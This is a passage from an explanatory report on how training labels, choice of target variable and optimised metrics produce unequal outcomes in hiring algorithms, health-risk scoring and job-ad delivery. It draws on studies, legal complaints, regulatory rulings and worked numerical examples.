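In the single-word example from the previous section, a model trained only on the men's records would give the word no weight. It would score every qualified applicant at 80%, the men's shortlisting rate, and all 200 qualified women would pass. Only 80 passed when the training data included the women's records. Adding twice as many women with equally biased labels would still leave résumés containing the word below the cut-off.

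Ceccon and colleagues tested this by flipping 20% of the group's positive labels and comparing a model trained on the whole group with one trained on none of it. Leaving the group out narrowed the gap in six of the eight comparisons, by as much as 0.13 for unmarried people. But most of these differences were small compared with the variation between training runs, and leaving out unmarried people also narrowed the gap when the labels were unaltered. The experiment gives good evidence that adding people with biased labels can fail to help, and weaker evidence that it does harm.

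The researchers warn against using their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They advise using scarce, carefully labelled records for testing before using them for training. A test also needs enough people. If a company has data on 30 suitable women and the software accepts 40% of them, the standard error of that figure is nine percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 25% or 55%.

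### Where the finding may not carry over

None of the seven datasets records hiring decisions. Also, removing 80% of a group from a large dataset can still leave many people. The chest X-ray data cover 30,805 patients, 46% of them women, so more than 2,000 women remained in the training portion after the removal. The same removal would leave an employer that has 100 women in its files with 20.

The experiment also removed people from some groups that were already scarce. People with the darkest skin types made up only 14% of the skin-image data, so the small effect of removing them doesn't show what would happen if a developer collected as many images of dark skin as of light skin.

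Speech recognition is a more serious exception. In a table, someone has already recorded each person's circumstances in columns such as age and education, which often predict the outcome in similar ways across groups. A speech recognition system has to learn which sounds correspond to which words, and this varies with accent. Training it on one accent may therefore do little to help it recognise another, much as the men's employment gaps were a poor guide to the women's.

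Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested 16 speech recognition systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. They measured the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words spoken. In each set they compared a standard accent with the accent the systems handled worst. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English against standard southern British English, to 26, for Vietnamese-accented English against mainstream US English. These gaps are larger than they would be for a typical accent, because each comparison uses the worst-served one.

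The gap shrank reliably in only two of the eight sets, and in one of those it had grown again by the latest releases. Some newer systems did much worse than older ones on some minority accents, in one case by 65 points. Metzger and colleagues attribute this partly to gaps in testing. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the developers' own technical reports used data meant to cover a range of accents, so a developer could release a system that had become worse for some speakers without noticing. Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) reports that OpenAI, Amazon and Google have projects to collect more varied speech. More recordings should help if they include the missing accents, but total hours are a poor guide to whether they do.

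### From a bad transcript to a lost job

Automated video interviews often turn an applicant's answers into text before scoring them, but errors in the transcript don't necessarily change the score. In *Automated Speech Recognition Bias in Personnel Selection*, Hickman, Langer and colleagues (2025) used two samples of mock video interviews, with 1,014 and 414 participants, and transcribed each interview once by hand and with four automatic methods. The commercial services were less accurate for some groups in nearly all the comparisons, which covered English as a second language, race and gender. But when scoring models were trained on the different transcripts, the errors caused no meaningful bias in the scores. The models matched the scores they were meant to reproduce about equally well across groups, and the differences between groups' average scores changed little.

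This is evidence that less accurate transcription for a group doesn't always lead to a gap in hiring. A scoring model may rely only on the general content of an answer, which can remain clear even when many words are wrong. But the study compared broad groups, so it can't rule out harm to the few people whose speech the software barely recognises.

Recruiters may also read the transcript themselves. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) found that viewers rated both a speaker and the content of a talk lower when automatic subtitles contained errors. The researchers varied the accent within the same video, so differences in faces and gestures could not explain the results. The study used a talk rather than a job interview, but employers also use automatic subtitles in video interviews. One person interviewed for *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026), a study of automated interviewers, described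 hiding an accent as stressful in itself.

The consequences could be greatest for deaf applicants. According to Fisher Phillips' *AI Screening Systems Face Fresh Scrutiny*, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed charges against the software company Intuit and the interview vendor HireVue on 19 March 2025, with Colorado's civil rights agency and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The *Complaint of Discrimination* concerns D.K., a Deaf Pawnee woman who speaks English with a deaf accent. She had worked for Intuit for several tax seasons, earned bonuses and led a team, and in 2024 she applied to become a seasonal manager.

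D.K. alleges that Intuit required a HireVue video interview and did not provide the human captioning she had requested. Intuit told her that the software had subtitles, but she found no way to turn them on and had to rely on her browser's automatic captions. Intuit rejected her, and she later received feedback advising her to "practice active listening". She argues in her complaint that HireVue's speech recognition probably transcribed her answers badly and probably lowered her score as a result. She cites a study in which several systems got, on average, half the words wrong for deaf and hard of hearing speakers.

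These are allegations, and the low score is an inference, because the complaint gives neither D.K.'s transcript nor her score. In a general statement to Axios, HireVue's chief science officer said its assessments help ensure that employers judge candidates only on job-related competencies and skills. The claim about transcription is more plausible because, according to the complaint, Intuit's own monitoring software had earlier misrecognised D.K.'s speech and wrongly recorded her as departing from a customer service script. The missing captions are a separate problem that more training data would not have solved.

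More data may also not help when a test measures the wrong thing. In October 2026 the ACLU filed a complaint in California about Emotify, an assessment that asks applicants to match facial expressions to emotions. The ACLU alleges that the assessment closely resembles diagnostic tests for autism and may screen out autistic people who could do the job. If so, adding autistic people to the data would only help the test measure more precisely a skill that the job may not require.

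## How does the definition of success favour some applicants?

The complaint about Emotify raises a problem that also affects target variables. A company that wants good workers can accurately record length of service without learning how well people work. A target variable has measurement validity to the extent that it captures the quality it is supposed to represent. Low validity is different from label bias. If someone left after 18 months, the label "stayed two years: no" is correct, but it may be poor evidence of how well that person worked.

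Cofone (2025) points out in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI* that designers often choose an outcome because there is plenty of data on it. For example, a company that hires two accountants a year can't train a model on its own accountants. It might instead use records of everyone it has hired, or of accountants across the industry, which are more plentiful but less relevant to the vacancy.

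### What employers record

Managers' ratings come closest to a direct judgement of someone's work. But even without prejudice, a rating depends on how much of the work the manager sees. If two people handle complaints equally well but one works evenings, after the manager has gone home, the other may get the better rating. A group whose members more often work evenings will then have lower ratings on average.

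Sales figures don't depend on a manager's opinion, but they do depend on how many customers an employee meets. Suppose two shop assistants each sell to one customer in ten. One works weekends and meets 300 customers a week, while the other works weekday mornings and meets 150, so they make 30 and 15 sales. If parents of young children more often work the quiet shifts, a model trained on total sales will learn to predict lower sales for parents. If the company had recorded how many customers each assistant met, it could remove this difference by using sales per customer instead.

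Length of service is easy to record and hard to dispute. However, people leave jobs because of long commutes, childcare, harassment, dismissal or a better offer. An excellent worker may have a short record because they received a better offer, and the data would count harassment, a fault of the workplace, against the person who left.

Some employers instead look for people who resemble their current staff. The assessment-game company pymetrics, for example, has used clients' current employees as its models of success. This approach gives weight to anything common among the staff, whether or not it helps them do the job. If 60% of employees but only 20% of applicants attended a nearby university, attending it triples an applicant's odds of being classed as similar to the staff. The university may be common among employees only because the company has always recruited there. Cofone gives the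 related example of a model that uses past appointments to predict who will make a good manager, and so overlooks capable people who don't fit the usual pattern.

A simple equation describes what these outcomes have in common:

recorded outcome = ability + circumstances + chance

Chance largely averages out in large groups, so the gap between two groups' average recorded outcomes is roughly the gap in ability plus the gap in circumstances. More data will help a model predict that total, but won't show how much of it comes from each.

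### A perfect predictor with unequal results

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for 60 places. Most of group A live near the office and most of group B live further away. In each group, 60 people would do the job well. Because of the commute, 70 people in group A would stay two years, compared with 50 in group B. Within each group, staying is unrelated to doing the job well.

The company's software predicts perfectly who will stay. It identifies 120 people who will, and the company fills its 60 places from them at random. The average results are as follows.

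| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would do the job well | 60 | 60 |
| Would stay two years | 70 | 50 |
| Hired | 35 | 25 |
| Hired and would do the job well | 21 | 15 |

Group B's selection rate is 0.25 and the other group's is 0.35, so group B's impact ratio is 0.71, below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. The data and the model contain no errors. The ratio would be the same with 12 places or 120, because it equals 50 divided by 70.

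An auditor's conclusion would depend on what "suitable" means. If it means staying two years, the true positive rate is 0.5 in both groups. If it means doing the job well, the rates are 21/60 (0.35) and 15/60 (0.25), a gap of 0.10. The company's hires are also no more likely to do the job well than randomly chosen applicants. 36 of the 60 would do it well, the same number the company could expect from a lottery among all 200 applicants.

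### Cost and need in a health algorithm

The best measurements of this effect come from American healthcare. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that helps hospitals choose patients for programmes offering extra nursing support and appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people in the United States each year. The programmes are meant for patients with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted patients' total medical spending in the following year. It based this prediction on the previous year's insurance claims and did not use race.

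The researchers obtained scores and medical records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for its programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

The algorithm's scores predicted spending similarly for the two groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. But at the threshold for automatic identification, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

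This happens because the health system spends $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including difficulty with transport or time off work, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. All the patients had insurance, so a lack of insurance can't explain the gap. Even a perfect forecast of cost would therefore have understated how ill Black patients were.

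To test the choice of target, the researchers trained three models of their own on two-thirds of the data, changing only the outcome each predicted. They then looked at the 3% of remaining patients whom each model scored highest.

| Target variable | Black share of top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
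| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. The new group accounted for a smaller share of total costs but almost the same share of avoidable costs, which are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. So a hospital hoping to prevent expensive emergencies would have lost very little by predicting illness instead of total cost.

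According to the study's summary, remedying the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. This larger increase comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. It shows the size of the disparity, while the rise from 14.1% to 26.7% resulted from changing the target.

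Doctors' judgement corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had enrolled people at random within each band of scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

After the researchers contacted the algorithm's maker, the company repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a prediction target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The paper describes a plan to build such changes into a future version. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported that the study named neither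 the algorithm nor its developer, and that eight of the largest US health insurers declined to comment.

In *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024) later applied a formal statistical test to the same data. They found that a different algorithm could be much fairer without losing accuracy, but they could not establish that one could be much more accurate without losing fairness.

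### From patients to applicants

Outside researchers rarely get as much access as Obermeyer and colleagues, who had a working system's inputs, scores and target variable, as well as the patients' later outcomes. They also had laboratory results, which measured illness separately from spending. Because they could change the target and keep everything else the same, the difference between their models is good evidence of the target's effect.

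The mechanism should also apply to hiring. Obermeyer and colleagues mention hiring algorithms that predict employment decisions or supervisors' ratings, both of which race and gender bias can affect. The size of the effect does not carry over, because it depends on how much the groups' circumstances differ in a particular workplace.

Hiring is also harder to study than medical care. A patient left out of the hospital's programme still visits doctors and has blood tests, while a rejected applicant leaves no record of how they would have worked. Few employers have anything like a blood test for job performance. Even the better medical measure is imperfect, because it counts only diagnosed conditions. If Black patients have less access to care, that count probably understates their illness, so the true disparity may be larger than the one the researchers measured.

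### The dispute over fairness and accuracy

Many people believe that making a model fairer must make it less accurate. Cofone finds versions of this claim in a Google policy paper, a call for research from the US defence agency DARPA and academic work in several fields. Psychologists who study hiring call it the diversity–validity dilemma, meaning the assessments that best predict performance also tend to produce the largest differences in pass rates between groups.

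The mathematical argument for a trade-off between fairness and accuracy is that if a model already has the lowest possible error, adding a rule about how it must treat groups can raise the error or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it. Error here means error in predicting the recorded target. If that target is biased, a model can move away from it and closer to the truth, as happened when the company in the single-word example removed the word. *How to be fair?* (2024) calls the trade-off false because researchers measure both fairness and accuracy on data that they assume to be biased.

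In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) used 856 school records that included both a person's prediction of how each student would do and the student's actual result. They trained models on the human predictions with various methods for increasing fairness. Fairer models were less accurate when scored against other human predictions, as is usually expected, but more accurate when scored against the students' actual results. The methods that had looked best when scored against human predictions did worse when scored against actual results.

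This is direct evidence that the choice of measure can reverse the result, but it comes from one small dataset. The researchers also note that the actual results probably contain some bias. Similar tests are rare because few datasets have both kinds of label. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) observes that fairness researchers often acknowledge that labels may be biased but seldom measure the bias.

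Biased labels can also distort the measurement of fairness. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers deliberately corrupted some of the labels for software that marks out parts of an image. On one set of photographs, as they raised the corruption from 50% to 75%, the gap between groups measured against the corrupted labels fell from 11.4% to 10.0%, so a developer with only those labels would have thought the software was becoming fairer. The gap measured against the clean labels rose from 5.5% to 17.0%.

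Cofone goes further and calls a general trade-off between fairness and accuracy a myth, arguing that fairness necessarily reduces accuracy only when three conditions hold: the definition of fairness doesn't itself include accuracy, the target closely tracks what the employer wants to predict, and the target isn't biased. The second and third conditions are persuasive, and the school experiment supports them. The first is weaker. Cofone argues that a definition such as equal true positive rates can't conflict with accuracy because it is itself about accuracy, but a company can make those rates equal by treating one group worse. The customer service screener in the first section accepted 45 of 60 suitable men and 12 of 30 suitable women. Rejecting another 21 suitable men would lower the men's rate to 0.40, the same as the women's, but the screener would make 21 more mistakes.

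Even when all three conditions hold, fairness may not reduce the number of successful hires. If the company with 60 places really does want people who will stay, it could hire 30 of them from each group, because there are 120 to choose from. Cofone describes research on a similar kind of flexibility, called model multiplicity, which finds that designers can usually build several equally accurate models that treat groups differently. With 120 places, however, hiring 60 people from each group would mean taking ten people from group B who would leave. Choosing people by group in either case could also count as disparate treatment under US law.

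The trade-off is partly an artefact of treating the recorded target as the truth. Whether a real trade-off exists in a particular case depends on what the employer is entitled to want.

### The employer's case for tenure and cost

An employer might reply that it values tenure in itself, because training a new worker costs money and customers suffer when experienced staff leave. If the company in the example ignored tenure and hired 30 capable people from each group, all 60 would do the job well, but on average 24 would leave within two years. If it could predict both ability and tenure, it would hire from the 42 people in group A and 30 in group B who would do the job well and stay. It would again hire 35 from group A and 25 from group B, an impact ratio of 0.71. A better measure of ability would therefore not remove the disparity if the employer still required people to stay.

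Obermeyer and colleagues accept a similar argument about cost. They call the manufacturer's choice reasonable because the programme exists partly to save money, and note that an industry comparison also judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. But they object that total cost is too broad, since the programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises and increase spending on some other care, such as home visits. Avoidable cost is closer to what a hospital hopes to reduce, and predicting it instead of total cost raised the Black share of the top group from 14.1% to 21.0%.

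An employer could define tenure more narrowly in the same way. If most of the expense comes from people who leave before finishing training, the employer could predict departures in the first three months instead of the first two years. It could also leave out departures it caused, such as redundancies. Neither change is certain to reduce the disparity, but each would bring the target closer to the employer's stated reason for using it.

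Under US law, an employer in such a dispute can argue that the practice is a business necessity. But as Auerbach and colleagues explain, even a necessary practice is unlawful if an alternative would serve the same purpose with less discriminatory effect.

Kim (2017), in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work*, argues that the business necessity defence is too easy to meet for software that searches data for correlations. An employer can defend a test by showing that it is "job related". But a model built from whatever correlates with a job outcome is always related to the job, so Kim calls the question of whether it is job related tautological. It is more useful to ask whether the correlation reflects a cause that will persist.

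The standard of proof is in dispute. For nearly 50 years, the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures have set out how employers can show that a test with unequal results is job-related. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. According to a commentary on Mondaq, the department would presume that selection procedures are job-related unless they have "no plausible job-relatedness". The law firm Husch Blackwell reports that former agency leaders dispute that standard. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission also plans to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines. Its agenda projected final action in November 2026, according to a National Law Review article written before any final rule. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out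 that employers would still be liable for disparate impact without the guidelines. But a presumption of job-relatedness would make tenure very easy to defend as a definition of success, because almost any employer can give a plausible reason for wanting people to stay.

### Evidence that could settle a dispute

An employer or a rejected applicant could use the main test from the health study, in which Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of people with the same score. A company could give applicants, including those it would have rejected, the kind of work test suggested earlier and have someone mark it without knowing who did it. If group B applicants do better on it than group A applicants with the same hiring score, the target understates group B's ability.

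With 200 people in each group, a 15-point gap in pass rates would be clear, but a five-point gap could easily be chance. People also choose the work test, and their choice could favour one group. Obermeyer and colleagues' results are more convincing because several measures of health, including diagnoses and laboratory tests, pointed in the same direction.

Both sides must agree on which outcome counts as the truth before they can look for a model that predicts it equally well with a smaller disparity. Auerbach and colleagues' procedure, which compares models on accuracy and fairness, uses part of the data to find an alternative and the rest to test whether the improvement could be due to chance. It repeats this with different random splits and takes the median result, which makes it harder for someone to report only a lucky split.

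A dispute about tenure also depends on why people leave. The company could offer a travel allowance or some remote work to a randomly chosen half of new employees with long commutes, then compare how many in each half stay. If the offer makes no difference, the company has a stronger case that it needs to select on tenure, but if more people stay, it has found another way to keep its staff. In the example, if such an arrangement meant that 70 people in group B would stay instead of 50, the company would hire 30 people from each group using the same perfect predictor.

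## How can optimising a neutral metric produce unequal results?

Even with accurate records and an undisputed definition of success, a company must still choose an objective to maximise or minimise. Optimising average error, cost per click or the ratio of two selection rates can leave one group worse off, even though these metrics look neutral because none of them names a group to favour.

### Average error and worst-group error

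A company might have 1,000 applicants, 900 in group A and 100 in group B, and two models to choose from. The lopsided model is very accurate for group A and poor for group B, while the even model is equally accurate for both.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided model: accuracy | 95% | 60% | 91.5% |
| Lopsided model: mistakes | 45 | 40 | 85 |
| Even model: accuracy | 90% | 90% | 90% |
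| Even model: mistakes | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Training that minimises the average error produces the lopsided model, because it makes 15 fewer mistakes. Group B makes up a tenth of the applicants, but almost half of that model's mistakes affect its members.

Which model has the higher overall accuracy depends on group B's share of the records, *s*. The lopsided model's overall accuracy is 95 − 35*s* per cent, which falls below the even model's 90% once *s* exceeds one-seventh. A company that expects half its future applicants to come from group B could therefore give that group's records more weight in training, and the even model would then score higher. But if group B makes up a tenth of the applicants, the records already have the right weights and the lopsided model makes the fewest mistakes, so the company has to decide whether making the fewest mistakes overall is what it wants.

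It could instead minimise the error of whichever group fares worst:

worst-group error = the larger of (error in group A, error in group B)

This is 40% for the lopsided model and 10% for the even one, so the company would choose the even model. That model would make 30 fewer mistakes about people in group B and 45 more about people in group A.

Worst-group error ranks a model that is 61% accurate for everyone above the lopsided model, although switching to it would prevent one mistake in group B and add 306 in group A. A group may also have the highest error because nothing in the data predicts its outcomes well. No model can then reduce that error much, and improving results for other groups does not lower the worst-group error. The ranking can also depend on chance, because an accuracy of 60% measured on 100 people has a standard error of about five percentage points. One compromise is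 to set a ceiling on every group's error, say 15%, and choose the model with the lowest average error among those that stay below it.

Using the lopsided model for group A and the even model for group B would reduce mistakes further, to 55. But applying a different rule to each group could count as disparate treatment.

### How an advertising auction divides an audience

Job advertising shows what happens when the objective is clicks or cost. The employer chooses who may see an advertisement, which is called targeting. The platform then decides which of those people do see it, which is called delivery. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, describe how Meta, the owner of Facebook, runs an auction each time it has a space to fill. The ad with the highest total value wins:

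total value = (advertiser's bid × estimated action rate) + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Suppose an employer bids $2 per click, the quality scores are zero, and the platform predicts that 2% of men and 1.5% of women will click. Showing the ad is worth 4 cents for a man and 3 cents for a woman. If a rival ad is worth 3.5 cents for everybody, the job ad reaches every man and no women. Rival ads vary in value, so real audiences are rarely this one-sided, but a small difference in predicted clicks can still cause a large difference in who sees the job ad.

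A platform can show an ad to men more often than to women even if women are just as interested. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) field-tested an ad for careers in science and technology that was meant to be gender-neutral, and the platform showed it disproportionately to men. In *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) attribute this result to competition among advertisers, which made women more expensive to reach.

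In a hypothetical case where 1,000 views of a job ad cost $5 for men and $8 for women, a $100 budget buys 20,000 views by men or 12,500 by women. Even if women were 50% more likely to click, each click from a man would still cost less. An algorithm that minimises the cost per click would therefore spend the whole budget on men, and the employer would see only the low price. That objective doesn't reward reaching both sexes, and the same would be true for an AI agent told only to maximise successful hires.

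Corpus and Koenecke name predicted relevance, competition and differing rates of engagement as three main causes of skewed delivery. Better prediction will not solve the last of these. If women are in fact less likely to click on a job ad, showing it equally to both sexes will produce fewer clicks than showing it to more men, even when the platform's predictions are perfect. But women's lower average click rate is poor evidence of how well the women who would have applied could do the job.

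### Testing who sees a job ad

Outsiders can't inspect the ad auction, so they buy ads and compare the audiences. In *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues introduced a method of running several ads with the same targeting, so that targeting can't explain a difference between audiences. Brody (2025), in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, summarises some of their results. Ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 72% white and 90% male. The audience for supermarket cashier ads was 85% female, and the audience for taxi-driving ads was 75% Black.

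Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) then ran job ads on Facebook and LinkedIn at the same time and to the same audience. According to Brody, delivery showed a statistically significant gender skew on Facebook but not on LinkedIn. The platforms have different users and advertisers, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the algorithm's effect, but it suggests that advertising a job online need not produce this kind of skew.

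In March 2019 Facebook settled a lawsuit by creating a separate portal for job, housing and credit ads, and said its algorithm there would not consider gender or race. ProPublica tested the new system with researchers from Northeastern University and the non-profit Upturn, and found that delivery was still biased. The algorithm could rely on proxies for race or gender, and delivery also varied with the content of the ad.

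### Making equal delivery the target

A US government case about housing ads led to a more direct remedy. Under a June 2022 settlement, described in the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, Meta developed the Variance Reduction System (VRS) to reduce racial and other disparities in ad delivery. Meta later voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads.

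VRS starts from the people an advertiser has targeted and works out each group's share of all the ads they saw in the previous 30 days. It then compares this expected share with the group's share of views of the ad in question. For gender:

variance = ½ × (|men's expected share − men's actual share| + |women's expected share − women's actual share|)

If men and women should each receive half of an ad's views but men receive 40% and women 60%, the variance is 0.1, meaning a tenth of the views would have to move from women to men. VRS reduces the variance by raising or lowering the ad's bids for particular users. Among housing ads with at least 1,000 views, the settlement required a variance of no more than 10% by gender for 91.7% of ads and by estimated race for 81%.

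Imana and colleagues tested Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) by running the same ad twice, once declared as a housing ad, which turns VRS on, and once undeclared. They used ads for things like hair care, golf and university courses, because advertisers have to declare real housing ads. They ran 36 of these pairs with a budget of $20 per ad. In all 18 comparisons by race, the variance was above 10% without VRS and below 10% with it. The variance by gender was already under 5% without VRS in 15 of 18 comparisons.

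The system met its target, but ads under VRS reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12.02% more. In four of six comparisons with the hair-care ad, fewer people in both groups saw the ad. This is called levelling down, because the gap narrows without either group gaining.

VRS had less effect when the researchers declared the hair-care ad as a job ad. Black users then received 55–60% of the views, compared with 43–44% when it was declared as a housing ad and 60–65% when it was undeclared. The variance stayed above 10%. This was a single ad run three times, and it did not advertise a job, so the result is only weak evidence that Meta applied a looser standard where the settlement did not bind it.

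A platform could also meet the settlement's target without helping many people. The measure counts views, so showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would give a variance of zero. It also counts every ad equally, whatever its size. In a sample of political ads that Imana and colleagues examined, the largest 19% received 78.9% of the views. If housing ads are similar, a platform could meet the 81% requirement for race and leave most views uncorrected. The researchers present these as gaps in the settlement and don't accuse Meta of exploiting them.

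In their tests, a simpler method reached more people in each group than VRS did in the vast majority of comparisons. It split the $20 into four campaigns of $5, for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Platforms bar US advertisers from targeting job ads by demographic group, so employers can't easily do this themselves. The platform would have to split the budget for them.

Corpus and Koenecke tried a similar approach on Google with a US state agency advertising support for small businesses. The agency wanted men and women to see its ads equally, but from April to November 2024 delivery was consistently skewed towards users Google labelled male. Separate campaigns for men and women would have excluded everyone whose gender Google couldn't infer, a group that may include more poor and non-binary people. The researchers designed their split to include these users, and it reduced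 the skew and cost less than targeting only users with known genders.

### Rulings on delivery

European equality bodies have ruled on job ads. The Dutch case began with tests by the campaign group Global Witness. Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, an October 2026 interview with a lawyer for one of the claimants, describes how the group took real vacancies from the job site Indeed and advertised them on Facebook with gender-neutral wording and pictures. After about a week, Facebook had shown the ads for electricians and mechanics mainly to men, and those for teachers and hairdressers mainly to women.

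On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm to prevent gender discrimination in job ads, according to *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (Dotto, 2025). The claimants did not have to explain how the algorithm worked. Their law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, says in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination* that the tests established a presumption of indirect discrimination, which Meta failed to refute. The institute did not find age discrimination, although Global Witness had also reported differences between age groups. Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

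France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion about gender on 10 October 2025. It gave Meta three months to report how it would make job ads non-discriminatory, according to NDTV's *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*. Meta said it disagreed and was assessing its options.

In the United States, the Justice Department had said that court oversight of VRS would last until 27 June 2026. In a separate case in Washington, D.C., about race and college ads, the court refused in July 2025 to dismiss the suit. It held that the alleged conduct, if proved, would be both disparate treatment and disparate impact under local law. Brody, who formerly led the legal team that developed the case, reports that Meta says it shows people the most relevant ads and that any discrepancies will even out at scale. Even if they did, equal totals could hide unequal access to particular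 jobs. For example, a woman who never sees an ad for an engineering post gains little from seeing more ads for cashier jobs.

### Two definitions of fairness that conflict

A developer could make fairness part of the objective, but would then have to choose a definition. One option is calibration, which requires a score to mean the same thing in every group. For example, 80% of the people in each group who score 80% should turn out to be suitable. Another option is equal error rates, which requires each group to have the same true positive rate (the share of suitable people who are recommended) and the same false positive rate (the share of unsuitable people who are recommended).

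Suppose 50 of 100 applicants in group A are suitable, and 32 of 100 in group B are. The software scores each applicant either 80% or 20% and recommends those who score 80%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 50 | 32 |
| Score 80% (recommended) | 50 | 20 |
| Suitable among them | 40 | 16 |
| Score 20% (not recommended) | 50 | 80 |
| Suitable among them | 10 | 16 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 50% |
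| False positive rate | 20% | 6% |

The scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups, yet the software recommends 80% of suitable people in group A and only half of those in group B. A rejected applicant from group B could rightly complain that equally suitable people in group A had a better chance, even though the vendor could truthfully call the scores accurate for everyone.

To raise group B's true positive rate to 80%, the company would have to recommend about 48 of the 80 low scorers, chosen at random. That would add roughly 10 suitable people and 38 unsuitable ones. Of the people recommended from group B, 38% would then be suitable, compared with 80% in group A. The false positive rate in group B would rise to 62%.

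A short calculation shows why no adjustment can remove the conflict. Let *p* be the share of a group that is suitable (its base rate) and *v* the share of its recommended people who are suitable. For every suitable person recommended, the software recommends (1 − *v*)/*v* unsuitable ones. Dividing by the number of unsuitable people in the group gives:

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × true positive rate

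For group B, the false positive rate is 32/68 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.5, or 6%. If two groups have the same *v* and the same true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The exceptions are trivial or very rare, such as software that never recommends an unsuitable person.

Chouldechova used this relation in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related result that doesn't depend on a cut-off in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2017). If scores are calibrated, the average score for suitable people and the average score for unsuitable people can't both be the same across groups, unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. In the example, the average score for suitable people is 68% in group A and 50% in group B.

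Both proofs take the base rates as given. In hiring, the figure of 32 would come from recorded labels, which may be biased or measure the wrong thing. If managers had failed to recognise 18 suitable people in group B, the true base rates would be equal and the proofs would not rule out satisfying both definitions. A developer who cites the impossibility results to defend unequal error rates therefore needs evidence that the difference in base rates is real.

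### The four-fifths rule as a test

The four-fifths rule avoids the conflict because it uses only selection rates and ignores who is suitable. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace it to guidance issued in California in 1972. They found no official reason for the 80% figure, but one account describes it as a compromise between people who wanted 70% and people who wanted 90%. The rule gave officials a quick way to decide which cases to examine at a time when formal statistical tests were hard for them to carry out.

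Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, stress that the four-fifths rule has never been a legal definition of discrimination. US courts generally prefer tests of statistical significance, which estimate how easily chance could have produced a gap. An impact ratio above or below 0.8 doesn't settle whether an employer's practice has a disparate impact.

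The four-fifths rule ignores the number of applicants. Raghavan and Kim compare a firm that hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women with one that hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women. Both have an impact ratio of 0.67, meaning that each firm hires women at two-thirds the rate of men. At the small firm, hiring one more woman and one fewer man would reverse the gap. The larger firm's gap is not conclusive either, because a standard test gives about a 10% probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large.

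The rule is also stricter when few applicants are selected. If an employer hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.75 and the rule flags it, though the gap amounts to five jobs per 1,000 Black applicants. The rule does not flag an employer that hires 90% and 73%, because the ratio is 0.81, even though that gap amounts to 170 jobs per 1,000.

### Tuning a model until it passes

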